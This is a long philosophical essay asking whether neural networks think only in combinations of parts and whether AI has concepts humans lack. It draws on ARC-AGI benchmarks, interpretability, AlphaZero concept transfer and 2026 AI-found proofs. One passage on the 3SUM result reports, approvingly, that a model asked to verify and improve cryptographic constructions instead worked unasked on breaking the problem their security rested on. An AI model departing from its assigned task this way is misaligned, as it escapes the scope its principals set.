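SCAN commands specify what to do. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) found in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* that working out which combination of actions will reach a goal is harder. They used a puzzle called TranSGrid, in which the network sees a six-by-six board of digits and a target board and has to find a series of moves that turns the first into the second. A move might shift a row, swap two columns or rotate a two-by-two block. Each move changes several cells, so later moves can undo or hide the effects of earlier ones.

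Seven transformers were trained from scratch on 30 million examples. The largest solved 79.6% of new boards made in the same way as the training boards, but only 55.3% of boards designed so that the moves interact, and 15.8% of the hardest of those. The gap remained even when the solutions were no longer than those in training. It closed when the moves barely interfered with one another, and also when the input spelled out every move but the last. So these networks combined parts well when each part did roughly the same thing wherever it occurred, but struggled when a part's effect depended on the others.

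These were small networks, and the strongest general models have improved very quickly on a related kind of puzzle, the ARC-AGI tests. A solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that every puzzle is different, so memorized answers don't help, and that the puzzles assume only basic knowledge, such as what an object is. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that most puzzles in the original set needed only one or two steps of reasoning, so a program could solve many of them by trying huge numbers of rules.

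*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder set of puzzles that tests whether a solver can combine known rules in new ways. In one puzzle, the solver has to crop the grid to a frame, resize the colored objects and fit each into a hole of the same shape. Others apply a rule repeatedly, with each step depending on the result of the last. The designers tested the puzzles on members of the public and kept only those that at least two people solved. On average, 75% of human attempts at a puzzle succeeded.

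In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0%, which Chollet and colleagues considered indistinguishable from noise. ARC Prize, the organization that runs the tests, reported a score of 37.6% for the best commercial model in December 2025. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 was scoring above 90%, as the newsletter writer Alberto reported in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Whatever kept neural networks from combining rules in 2025 was therefore not a permanent limitation.

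The newest test in the series consists of small games without instructions, so players have to discover both the rules and the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the test setup also preserved its earlier reasoning. In the second setup, it needed fewer actions than the typical human on 96% of levels. The model wrote its notes in a shorthand that it made up for each game. One note recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", where 8 and 10 stood for colored mechanisms.

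This is a small symbolic language with reusable parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a network might implement a symbol system, and a model that writes down symbols, reads them back and updates them literally implements one. The model's success is therefore poor evidence for a way of thinking that doesn't combine parts.

ARC puzzles measure how well a solver can find a rule from a few examples when the rule is made of familiar elements, such as objects, counts and symmetries. They can't show whether the solver could find other kinds of rules, because the designers use only these elements. ARC Prize also points out that its games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Philosophical questions are even less like the puzzles, since nobody has a set of solved examples for them.

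A correct grid does not show which rule produced it, either. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models to state their rules on 480 simpler puzzles. OpenAI's o3 got 77.1% of the grids right when given them as text, compared with 73.0% for people, but only 5.6% when given them as images. The models' rules captured the designers' intended idea considerably less often than people's did. In one puzzle, the answer was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead ranked the shapes by size, broke ties using the numbers that stood for colors, and removed the first two. That rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

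Gemini's rule is as combinatorial as the human one. Both involve picking out objects, ordering them and removing two, and they differ only in the property used to order the objects. A machine can therefore depart from human concepts while keeping to the CALM format.

Consistency is another way to check whether a solver has grasped a rule. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) made 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model solved 63.5% of the grids, but it solved all ten for fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If its errors had been spread randomly across the grids, it would have solved all ten for only about 1% of the puzzles, since 0.635 to the tenth power is about 0.01. If it had either fully grasped or entirely missed each rule, it would have solved all ten for about 63.5%. The actual result falls between these, so the model mastered some rules and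 applied many others inconsistently. The study tested only models with public weights, which are some months behind the best models.

### Looking inside the network

A model's answers alone don't show whether it represents a problem in parts, so Mondorf and colleagues also compared the models' internal states as they worked on different puzzles. The states clustered by what the solver had to do to the objects, such as recolor, remove or move them. Puzzles about moving objects often clustered together even when their rules were otherwise quite different. The clusters did not follow the broader ideas the designers had used to sort the puzzles, such as inside and outside.

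Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of models, have a more detailed picture of such representations. At each step, a language model's internal state is a long list of numbers. In the standard account, each property the model tracks, called a feature, corresponds to a direction, and the state is the sum of the features present. In a state of only two numbers, "this text is in French" might add (3, 0) and "this text is a question" might add (0, 2). A French question then gives (3, 2), and later parts of the model can read either property from the sum.

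Models seem to store more features than there are numbers in their states. Three features can share two numbers if their directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, a later unit multiplies each number in the state by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. If only the first feature is present, the three readings are 1, 0 and 0. If the first two are present, the state is their sum, (0.5, 0.87), and the readings are about 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The signals are weaker but still clear. This works as long as only a few features are present at a time.

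To recover the features, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the model's state by adding up a few directions from a very long list. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic did this for Claude 3 Sonnet with lists of up to 34 million directions. One direction corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they strengthened it, the model kept bringing up the bridge.

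A circuit is a set of links through which some features strengthen or weaken others. In 2025, another Anthropic team traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had identified the state first and then its capital, and the second step still worked when the researchers changed the state. This is the kind of recombination that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted, though one case does not show that a network always does it.

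*Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) offers evidence that such structure matters. The study measured how well a single function could predict a transformer's representation of a phrase like "jump twice" from those of its parts. Extra training that made the representations more predictable in this way also improved accuracy on new combinations, at least when the training data were noisy. The effect was statistically significant but came from small networks on SCAN-like tasks.

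Researchers are far from fully decomposing large models. The 2024 reconstruction of Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the model's internal state. When researchers at OpenAI replaced GPT-4's internal states with reconstructed ones, the model performed roughly as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The team that traced the Dallas circuit said its method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

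Some features also take more than one direction to represent. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues found that several language models represent the days of the week as seven points around a circle. Each day is about 51 degrees from the next, so a model can add two days to Saturday by turning about 103 degrees, which gives Monday. Each point is represented by two numbers, and neither means anything without the other. This is evidence against the standard view that features are single directions, but not against the idea that networks think in combinations, because the points are still elements and the turn is still a rule.

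The unexplained remainder could mean that models also think in some way that doesn't involve parts, but it could equally consist of features that the list was too short to include, or of errors by the method. A sparse autoencoder can't distinguish between these explanations, because it always returns a sum of directions. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues ran the method on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing, and it still produced features that scored about as well as those from trained models on an automatic test of how easy they are to interpret.

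The ARC-style puzzles have a similar weakness. Mondorf and colleagues generated each puzzle from a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action, so any pattern in a model's responses was likely to reflect those three ingredients. If McGinn is right about human reason, researchers looking for elements and rules will find them wherever they exist in a machine, but may have no way to notice anything else. So there is good evidence that networks use combinatorial representations, but no good evidence that they use nothing else.

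### Why efficient computation breaks into small steps

There is also a mathematical argument that combination is unavoidable for any machine. Tomaso Poggio and his co-authors have long asked why deep networks, which have many layers, can learn functions with many inputs. *Why and When Can Deep -- but Not Shallow -- Networks Avoid the Curse* (2016) suggests that the tasks are part of the reason. If a function is a composition of simpler ones, a learner has a smaller range of functions to consider and makes fewer errors on new cases.

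*Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of deep learning, defines a function of *d* inputs as compositionally sparse if it is a composition of simpler functions that each depend on at most a small, fixed number of variables. The number of simpler functions must also grow no faster than some fixed power of *d*.

For example, the parity rule gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. For 100 inputs, a full table of the rule would need more than 10³⁰ rows. But a machine can apply exclusive or (XOR) to the first two inputs, then to the result and the third input, and so on. That takes 99 steps, each with a four-row table, so 396 rows are enough.

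Poggio and Maia Fraser stated in 2024 that every function a computer can calculate efficiently is compositionally sparse. "Efficiently" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. *Position* proves the claim from the standard fact that any efficient computation can be rewritten as a circuit of simple gates, such as AND and OR. Each gate has only a few inputs, and the number of gates also grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. The gates are the simpler functions that the definition of compositional sparsity requires.

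*Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) gives the path of an object under the gravity of many others as a counterexample, saying that it does not come from a few functions that each depend on a few inputs. But the definition of compositional sparsity allows many functions, as long as their number doesn't grow too fast. Ten bodies form 45 pairs, and the force within each pair depends only on the properties of those two bodies. A computer can calculate the force for each pair, add the forces two at a time, move every body a little and repeat. The path is compositionally sparse as long as the number of repetitions stays reasonable, which may fail for very long or very precise forecasts.

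The same paper quotes an earlier conjecture from Poggio's group that compositionality "is imposed by the wiring of our cortex" and shows up in language. That is close to McGinn's view, and it would mean that a machine with different wiring might not think in combinations. The theorem instead traces compositionality to efficient computation, so it would apply to every practical digital computer.

But composition in the theorem's sense requires much less than the CALM format does. The parts can be single gates that mean nothing to anyone, combined in ways no one can follow. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a network will find the parts. The lamp that depends on ten switches out of a hundred is compositionally sparse, yet it is very hard for networks to learn.

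A calculation can also split into small parts when the thing it describes doesn't, as with the two kinds of photon pair, A and B. With upright filters, the amplitude for both photons passing is about 0.71 in either kind of pair. The amplitude for both being blocked is 0.71 in an A pair and −0.71 in a B pair. To find the amplitude for both photons passing filters tilted at 45 degrees, a physicist adds the pair's two amplitudes and halves the sum. For an A pair this gives 0.71, and squaring it gives a chance of about one half. For a B pair it gives zero, so the two photons never both pass. Each step uses one or two numbers, but the minus sign that makes the difference belongs to the pair, not to either photon.

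### A habit or a restriction

A system can calculate in small combinatorial steps and still represent something that is not a combination of its parts. A network with compositional representations is not necessarily limited to CALM explanations. The theorem adds nothing on the wide reading of CALM, because every computable theory then counts as CALM, and it has no bearing on which theories a machine can hold if CALM is read more narrowly as compositional.

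The experiments suggest that reusable parts let a network learn from fewer examples. A network that has learned what "twice" does in general needs one example of a new verb, compared with dozens for a network without the general rule. Training rewards accuracy on a limited supply of examples, so it favors reusable parts wherever they work. This is a preference bias rather than a restriction bias, meaning that networks tend toward reusable parts but can also learn in other ways.

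Networks also learn things that don't break down into parts, though these are harder to learn. Fodor and Pylyshyn mention idioms as exceptions to compositional language. A reader who knows only the words "kicked" and "bucket" can't infer that a man who kicked the bucket has died. Language models handle familiar idioms well, but they have to learn each one separately. The same model can therefore contain both a grammar and a long list of exceptions.

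Escaping the CALM format would require a somewhat different ability. McGinn's Martians have an explanation that is neither a combination of parts nor an isolated fact, like an entry in a phrase book. No experiment has shown that a network can find such an explanation, and one that could show this is hard to design because nobody can say what the explanation would look like.

The preference could still matter a great deal in practice. Ana would drop her favorite rule for the lamp once she saw it fail, but nobody knows of an observation that would make someone drop a theory of consciousness in the same way. If nothing counted against combinatorial theories, a network that prefers them could keep producing them indefinitely, and from the outside it would look just like a network that could not produce anything else.

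## Whether AI has formed concepts that humans lack

Whether or not networks can escape the CALM format, researchers can study whether AI systems have already learned anything beyond what people know or could learn.

Language models could form concepts that humans lack, even though they learn from human writing. People write down things they don't understand, such as tables of measurements, and a model could find patterns there that nobody has noticed.

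### Whether networks converge

A stronger reason to expect shared limits would be that successful learners all end up with much the same representations. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that as neural networks grow and learn more tasks, their representations approach a single statistical model of reality, whatever data the networks started from. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Images and texts are like the shadows, and networks trained on either would have to work out the same world behind them.

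Huh and colleagues give several reasons to expect this. Few representations are good enough for many tasks at once, so each new task leaves a network with fewer options. A larger network can also represent more functions, so it is more likely to be able to reach the best one.

To test the idea, Huh and colleagues gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. For each item, they listed the ten others that a vision model represented as most similar (its neighbors), did the same for a language model, and counted how many items were on both lists. The score is the average number of shared items divided by ten. With 1,024 items, two unrelated models would share about 0.1 neighbors per item on average (10 × 10 ÷ 1,023), for a score of about 0.01. Language models that were better at predicting text scored higher. The best scores were around 0.16, or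 one to two shared neighbors out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether that is a lot.

Later work has disputed both the size and the nature of the trend. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the comparison with up to a million items and found that the link between a model's language ability and its agreement with vision models weakened as the set grew. A small set may contain only two pictures of churches, so any competent model will pair them. In a set with thousands of churches, two models share neighbors only if they agree on much finer details.

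How similar two models look also depends on the measure. Suppose one model places a cat, a dog, a car and a truck on a line at 0, 1, 10 and 11, and another places them at 0, 1, 3 and 4. The nearest neighbors are the same in both models, since the cat is closest to the dog and the car to the truck. The shortest set of links that joins all four items is also the same. But the gap between the dog and the car is nine times the gap between the cat and the dog in the first model, and only twice that gap in the second.

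Huh and colleagues also tried centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure that compares all the similarities at once, and found only a very weak trend, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out. Measures of this kind can also mislead. If a network describes each item with far more numbers than there are items, unrelated items end up almost equally far apart. Two networks with nothing in common can then get a high score because both have this same even spacing. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected for the similarity expected by chance. After the correction, the trend towards similarity in the overall arrangement largely vanished, but the agreement about near neighbors remained.

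*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that larger models agreed more about both neighborhoods and the links that join all the items, though the trend for links weakened as the measure required closer agreement about exact distances. The models in the cat and dog example agree in this way. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) ranks the kinds of agreement by strength, so that researchers can say which kind two models have reached.

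So there is some convergence, but looser than the original hypothesis suggested. This convergence would bear on human limits only if people were converging too. Huh and colleagues cite studies in which networks resemble brains, and others in which networks and people agree about which images look alike. The review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives a test. If brains share the representation that models are approaching, whatever makes models more alike, such as greater size, should also make them more like brains.

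Even if the test succeeded, it wouldn't follow that AI shares human limits, because the networks could be converging on reality while people might be further from it. Huh and colleagues also note that learners with different senses may never converge completely, since touch can convey an object's shape but not its color. That agrees with McGinn's 2026 remark that AI lacks the biases of sensory beings. These studies compare which photographs and captions a model treats as similar, and a model could match people exactly on that and still explain things very differently.

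### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call a mind familiar to the extent that it thinks like us and strange to the extent that it doesn't. A mind can be outwardly familiar but inwardly strange if it gives the answers a person would give but reaches them in a different way. They expect AI to be strange, combining superhuman ability with errors that few people would make, sometimes on the same kind of task.

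They reject the usual picture, in which AI climbs a single scale from narrow ability through human level to superintelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are enormously many goals and environments, and no neutral way to weight them. Humans learn languages easily but are poor at abstract logic, and their working memory is tiny compared with a computer's. So an AI system may make silly mistakes and still have general intelligence, and a high score on an IQ test doesn't prove that it has abilities outside the test.

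This fits McGinn's idea that different minds have different gaps. But a machine can have strange abilities without any new concepts. A pocket calculator is far better than people at arithmetic, but it has no concepts that people lack.

Image classifiers, programs that identify what a picture shows, provide a better example. A change to a photograph too small for people to notice can make a classifier name the wrong object. Critics took this as proof that the programs don't really understand what they classify. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer the explanation Andrew Ilyas and colleagues gave in 2019, that the classifier is responding to something that is in the image. Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures to fool one network and labeled them with its mistaken answers, so that nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these pictures could still classify ordinary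 photographs fairly well, so it must have learned patterns that do go with each kind of object but that people can't see.

These patterns are invisible partly because they are spread over the whole picture. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. Suppose a unit multiplies each number by 0.1 or −0.1 and adds the results, and someone changes every number by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the total. The total rises by about 150, although nobody could see any of the changes.

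*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that another intelligence could differ from humans in what it knows or in the distinctions it uses to organize that knowledge. The classifiers differ in the second way, which is closer to having a concept that people lack. But people are not closed to these patterns, just as they are not closed to ultraviolet light. They can't see the patterns, but they can find them with a computer. The patterns are also sums of small parts, which fits the CALM format.

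Different neural networks can also converge on patterns that no person perceives. For example, a picture altered to fool one network often fools others.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess is a good place to look for machine concepts, because people have written about it for centuries and the best programs play much better than any human. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts could be decoded from the network's internal state.

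AI may have formed other concepts that humans lack. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the center, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which do more to determine how well it plays. They describe these deeper layers as drifting toward "alien representations". But the drop in accuracy doesn't by itself show that the network has formed new concepts, because it may just not retain human concepts after using them to choose a move.

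In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked directly for concepts that AlphaZero had learned and people lacked, aiming to teach those concepts to people.

AlphaZero chooses moves by searching through possible continuations, so for any position it selects one line of play and rejects others. Schut and colleagues looked for a direction in the network's internal state that is more strongly present at every step of the selected line than at the same step of a rejected one. Suppose the state consists of three numbers. The selected line takes it to (2, 1, 5) and then (3, 1, 4), while a rejected line takes it to (0, 1, 5) and then (1, 1, 4). Only the first number differs between the lines, so the direction is (1, 0, 0). The real states contain far more numbers, and the method favors directions that use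 as few of them as possible.

Most directions found in this way are not useful concepts, so the researchers applied two filters:

- Teachability. They showed another AI agent some positions that illustrated the concept, and kept the concept only if the agent then played such positions better.
- Novelty. They kept a concept only if it contained information that was present in AlphaZero's games and missing from human ones.

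According to the preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the first filter removed 97.6% of the concepts and the second removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving 17 or 18 of every thousand.

Four of the world's best grandmasters, including current and former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The table gives the percentage of puzzles on which each player chose AlphaZero's move.

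| Player | Before studying the solutions | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, including the ones they studied. The percentages fit 12 puzzles per stage for three of the players and 16 for the fourth. With those counts, the group would have solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 afterwards. Everyone improved, but the numbers are small, and the fourth player's gain would be a single puzzle. All four players had the lesson, so the scores can't separate the effect of learning the concepts from that of getting used to AlphaZero's unusual moves.

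One of the puzzles illustrates such a concept. White has an attack on the black king, and most players would continue it by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first rank to regroup on the other side of the board. This plan is slow and eases the pressure on the king, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

A chess player can understand this plan once someone points it out. Schut and colleagues say that the new concepts often combine familiar ones in ways that go against the usual human principles. They suspect that people form early habits about which ideas matter in which positions, while AlphaZero formed its own. The human habits, such as protecting the queen, are biases that lessons can correct.

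The experiment couldn't have found a concept that humans are unable to learn, because the researchers were looking for ones that could be taught. Most of the directions they discarded were probably noise, but if any represented a concept that only a much stronger player could use, the other agent might have failed to learn it, and the filter would have removed it. One of the grandmasters did not learn one of the concepts, but a single failure to learn from a few examples is weak evidence of a limit on human minds.

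### The proofs of 2026

In 2026, AI systems began to solve famous mathematical problems that people had tried and failed to solve. Whether they needed new concepts to do so depends on the proofs.

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers. Finding the shortest route between every pair of places on a map with *n* places takes about *n*³ steps. For decades, researchers managed only slight improvements. Many came to assume that no method could reduce the exponents, and used this assumption to argue that hundreds of other problems were also hard.

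Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted both assumptions and overturned a basic belief in the field. Their methods take about *n*^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and *n*^2.9995 for APSP. For a list of a million numbers, lowering the 3SUM exponent from 2 saves only about 1% of the steps, and the new method has so much overhead that it may be useless in practice.

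Anthropic's model Claude found the central algorithm. An employee had asked an internal version of the model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions. The model instead developed a faster way to solve the problem their security depended on. It did this without human input, producing 16 million tokens, or pieces of words.

The idea is fairly easy to describe. Suppose there are many readers, equally many writers and a small number of clubs, and someone wants to know how many clubs certain reader–writer pairs have in common. One way is to compare each pair's lists of clubs. Another is to multiply two membership tables, which gives the answer for every possible pair at once, including those nobody asked about.

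Fast methods for multiplying tables split the job into smaller jobs, and split those again, like the branches of a tree. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two-by-two tables with seven multiplications instead of eight. Over ten rounds of splitting, that reduces the number of multiplications from 8¹⁰, about 1.07 billion, to 7¹⁰, about 282 million. Claude's algorithm starts from a later method of the same type and follows only the branches that lead to a wanted pair. That method is built on an identity, discovered by Arnold Schönhage, that lets most branches serve many pairs at once. So although each pair needs many branches, a small set of pairs needs only a small part of the tree.

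Mathematicians could follow this algorithm and improve on it. Alman and Vassilevska Williams say they worked to "understand, simplify, strengthen, and extend" it. They explained it without the field's specialized language so that nonexperts could read it. They replaced part of the model's argument with known results and developed a version that answers questions about single pairs as they arrive, which refuted several more conjectures. With Claude, they also found slightly faster algorithms, but left them out because they were much more complicated. An Anthropic model later checked the main results in Lean, a program that verifies proofs line by line.

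The ingredients of the core algorithm date from 1969 to 1982. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried a similar approach with other identities and failed. Researchers also thought of table multiplication as a tool for finding all the answers, not a few selected ones, so it seemed unlikely to help here. As with the chess plans, a habit of thought and the amount of searching required had kept people from the answer.

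An even larger search dealt with the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), an internal OpenAI model proved that a solution of the three-dimensional equations can develop a singularity in a finite time, meaning that some quantity in the flow grows without limit. Roughly 10,000 agents worked on the problem for about a week, at a cost of millions of dollars.

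No group of mathematicians could search on that scale, but the approach came from people. Scientific American reported that the proof used "forcing", in which an outside force acts on the fluid, and that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed this approach.

Neither result tests McGinn's conjecture. Mathematics is one of his model CALM subjects, so he would expect a system that combines elements under rules to do well at it. A proof is itself combinatorial, and Lean can check it because each line follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Even a proof that no person could follow would not be evidence that an AI had escaped the limits of CALM thinking. It might only be too long, like the checks behind the four-color theorem, and lacking the time to follow a proof is different from being cognitively closed to it. The same applies to AlphaZero, because chess is also combinatorial.

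But the proofs weaken one of McGinn's supporting arguments. He treats philosophers' long failure to answer their questions as a sign that the human mind is unsuited to them. Experts also failed for decades to find a better method for 3SUM, and their failure persuaded many of them that none existed, although the ideas needed to find one had already been published. McGinn could reply that philosophers have been stuck for much longer, and that mathematicians kept making progress on related problems while philosophers still disagree about what an answer would look like. That reply has some force, but the record of failure alone is weaker evidence than it seemed before the proofs.

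### Questions without a checkable answer

AI has done best on tasks where a computer or an experiment can check the answer. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. One likely cause is that training works best on answers a program can check, such as proofs.

Judging research is an open-ended task. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs (about 55), compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models. Two scored close to chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. An earlier version of Astra had scored 99.9% on the games of ARC-AGI-3,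 so a general lack of reasoning ability does not explain its low score.

The results are evidence that skill at verifiable tasks doesn't necessarily carry over to judgment. But *TASTE* is a flawed test of whether AI can understand more than people do, because it uses experts' opinions as the answer key, as any test of this kind would. A model that understood safety research better than the experts would lose points whenever it disagreed with them, and nobody could tell its insights from its mistakes until it was clear which research had succeeded. A low score could therefore come from either poor or unusually good judgment, although poor judgment is much more likely for models that score near chance.

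Philosophy is harder still, because safety proposals eventually succeed or fail, whereas a theory of free will may never face such a test.

### What would count as escape

An AI system would give real evidence of having escaped the limits McGinn describes if it explained one of the problems on his list. Suppose a system produced a theory of consciousness that predicted, from brain measurements alone, how a new drug would change the way colors look to people. If the predictions kept coming true for drugs unlike any in the system's training data, the theory would deserve to be taken seriously.

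Neither prediction alone nor a formula that correctly described every feeling would satisfy McGinn. So the system would also have to answer questions that people can't answer from a list of correlations, such as whether an animal with a very different brain feels pain, and why. People could check only some of its answers, but the more of those that turned out to be right, the more reason they would have to trust the rest.

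It would also matter whether people could learn the theory. Researchers could adapt the design that Schut and colleagues used with AlphaZero to look for concepts that people cannot learn. They would first find concepts that one AI system can teach another from a few examples and that make the second system better at some checkable task. They would then try to teach the same concepts to people. If a concept was simple enough for the second system to learn quickly, but no person learned it however long the lessons went on, it would be a good candidate for something beyond human minds. Chess would be a convenient place to start because performance is easy to measure, though a result there would concern human limits in general and not the questions on McGinn's list.

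The theory's length would also matter. If it took a million steps to state, people might fail to grasp it only because they lacked the time and memory. A theory of a few pages that experts could recite and apply but still not understand would be much stronger evidence, although quantum mechanics already nearly fits that description.

The theory's origin would also matter. A language model is trained on most of what philosophers have written, so its theory could easily be a new mixture of old positions. The case would be stronger if the theory came from a system that had learned without philosophical texts, as AlphaZero learned without human games. It would be stronger again if several systems with different designs and training data independently arrived at the same theory, although they could share a bias that led them all to the same mistake.

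The experiment could also count against McGinn. If philosophers learned from the machine as the grandmasters did, and understood its theory well enough to extend it themselves, then the question would have been hard for people but never closed to them.

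## Which moral questions could be closed to humans

None of the problems on McGinn's list is a moral question. A machine that explained consciousness might therefore be no better than people at judging when a war is just. Whether it could be better depends partly on whether a mind can be closed to moral questions at all, and McGinn's remarks on ethics support both answers.

### An issue and a possible mystery

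In a 1993 book, McGinn put ethics and politics among the issues that no scientific theory is suited to settle. Near the end, he includes them in the work that would remain for philosophers if he is right about the mysteries, along with the analysis of concepts and the systematization of the sciences. So he evidently thought people could make some progress on ethical and political questions.

His chapter on knowledge gained by reasoning alone treats one question about ethics differently. It is hard to explain how anyone could know that cruelty is wrong, because wrongness, unlike a visible object, doesn't send out signals. Only what is the case can act on the senses, while a moral truth concerns what ought to be the case. In McGinn's words, "Retinae do not resonate to the right." He finds that philosophers have responded in the same four ways as they do to his mysteries:

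- Some reduce moral knowledge to knowledge of ordinary facts, such as what people want or how much happiness each person has.
- Others accept it as basic and think it is a mistake to model it on other kinds of knowledge.
- Others trace it to God, whose commands make acts right or wrong.
- Others deny that it exists, because they think moral sentences are exclamations or urgings, which can't be true or false.

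Elsewhere in the book, McGinn takes this pattern as a sign of a mystery. He doesn't explicitly call ethical knowledge a mystery, but he does say that knowledge of what ought to be raises much the same problems as knowledge of numbers. On his account, then, the best candidate for closure is a question in metaethics, such as "How can anyone know what is right?", rather than one in first-order ethics, such as "Is it right to break this promise?"

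Even if humans could never understand how they know moral truths, they could still answer first-order moral questions. Children learn that 7 + 5 = 12, although philosophers still disagree about how a mind can know anything about numbers. Similarly, someone could know that cruelty is wrong without a theory of how they know it.

It is also unclear that people are stuck on the metaethical question in the way McGinn thinks they are on consciousness. For numbers, he suggests that abstract things might be part of the nature of reason, so that knowing about them would be a kind of self-knowledge, but he admits that he can't make the idea clear. Philosophers have worked out a similar idea about morality in some detail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), Christine Korsgaard and other followers of Kant argue that accepting a basic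 moral principle is part of being a rational agent at all. If so, nobody needs to receive a signal from a moral fact, because anyone who acts for reasons has already accepted the principle. Many philosophers doubt this, since a careful thief seems to be a rational agent too. But people can understand the proposal and argue about it, whereas McGinn thinks they can't even form the right kind of idea about consciousness.

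Simon Blackburn (2018), reviewing McGinn's *Philosophical Provocations*, suspects that the method of analyzing concepts is at fault. He accepts that it can't solve some problems, and mentions the impasse G. E. Moore reached in ethics. But he thinks David Hume and Adam Smith did better by studying human psychology and its origins. Their kind of explanation uses familiar materials such as sympathy, habit and social pressure. It may explain only why people have moral beliefs, not how any of those beliefs could be knowledge. The problem would then remain unsolved for anyone who thinks there are moral facts, though not for someone who thinks there is nothing further to explain.

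McGinn is in the second camp, since Blackburn lists moral facts among the things McGinn takes to be real. That complicates his label of "issue" for ethics, because an issue might still have a true answer that people can't reach. In a later essay, "Realism Redefined", McGinn points out that realism about a subject comes in degrees. A strong moral realist can hold that moral values "might exist and yet not be discoverable by moral agents". A more moderate realist can hold that moral truth doesn't depend on what anyone believes but must be discoverable in principle by moral agents. Only the strong version allows for closure in first-order ethics.

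### Adding up reasons

If human minds can handle only what fits the CALM format, they can handle first-order ethics only if it fits. Some moral theories clearly do. Utilitarians think the right act is the one that produces the greatest total welfare. If an act gives three people 5 units of welfare each and reduces a fourth person's welfare by 10, the total is 3 × 5 − 10 = 5, so on this view the act is better than doing nothing. The elements are individual gains and losses, and the rule for combining them is addition.

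McGinn has proposed an even simpler moral theory. In "Moral Minimalism" he reduces moral duty to one principle, which is to do no harm. He argues that the rules against lying, stealing and breaking promises are all special cases of this principle, and that making people happier than they already are is admirable but optional. He models the theory on minimalism in linguistics, which tries to explain grammar with as little machinery as possible. Since he regards linguistics as a clear success of CALM thinking, he at least doesn't seem to think that the CALM format is useless in ethics.

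Other moral judgments are harder to add up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* discusses a pair of cases from the philosopher James Rachels. Smith will inherit money if his young cousin dies, so he drowns the boy in the bath. Jones has the same plan, but his cousin slips, hits his head and drowns while Jones stands and watches. Jones only lets his cousin die, yet his behavior seems just as bad as Smith's. Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

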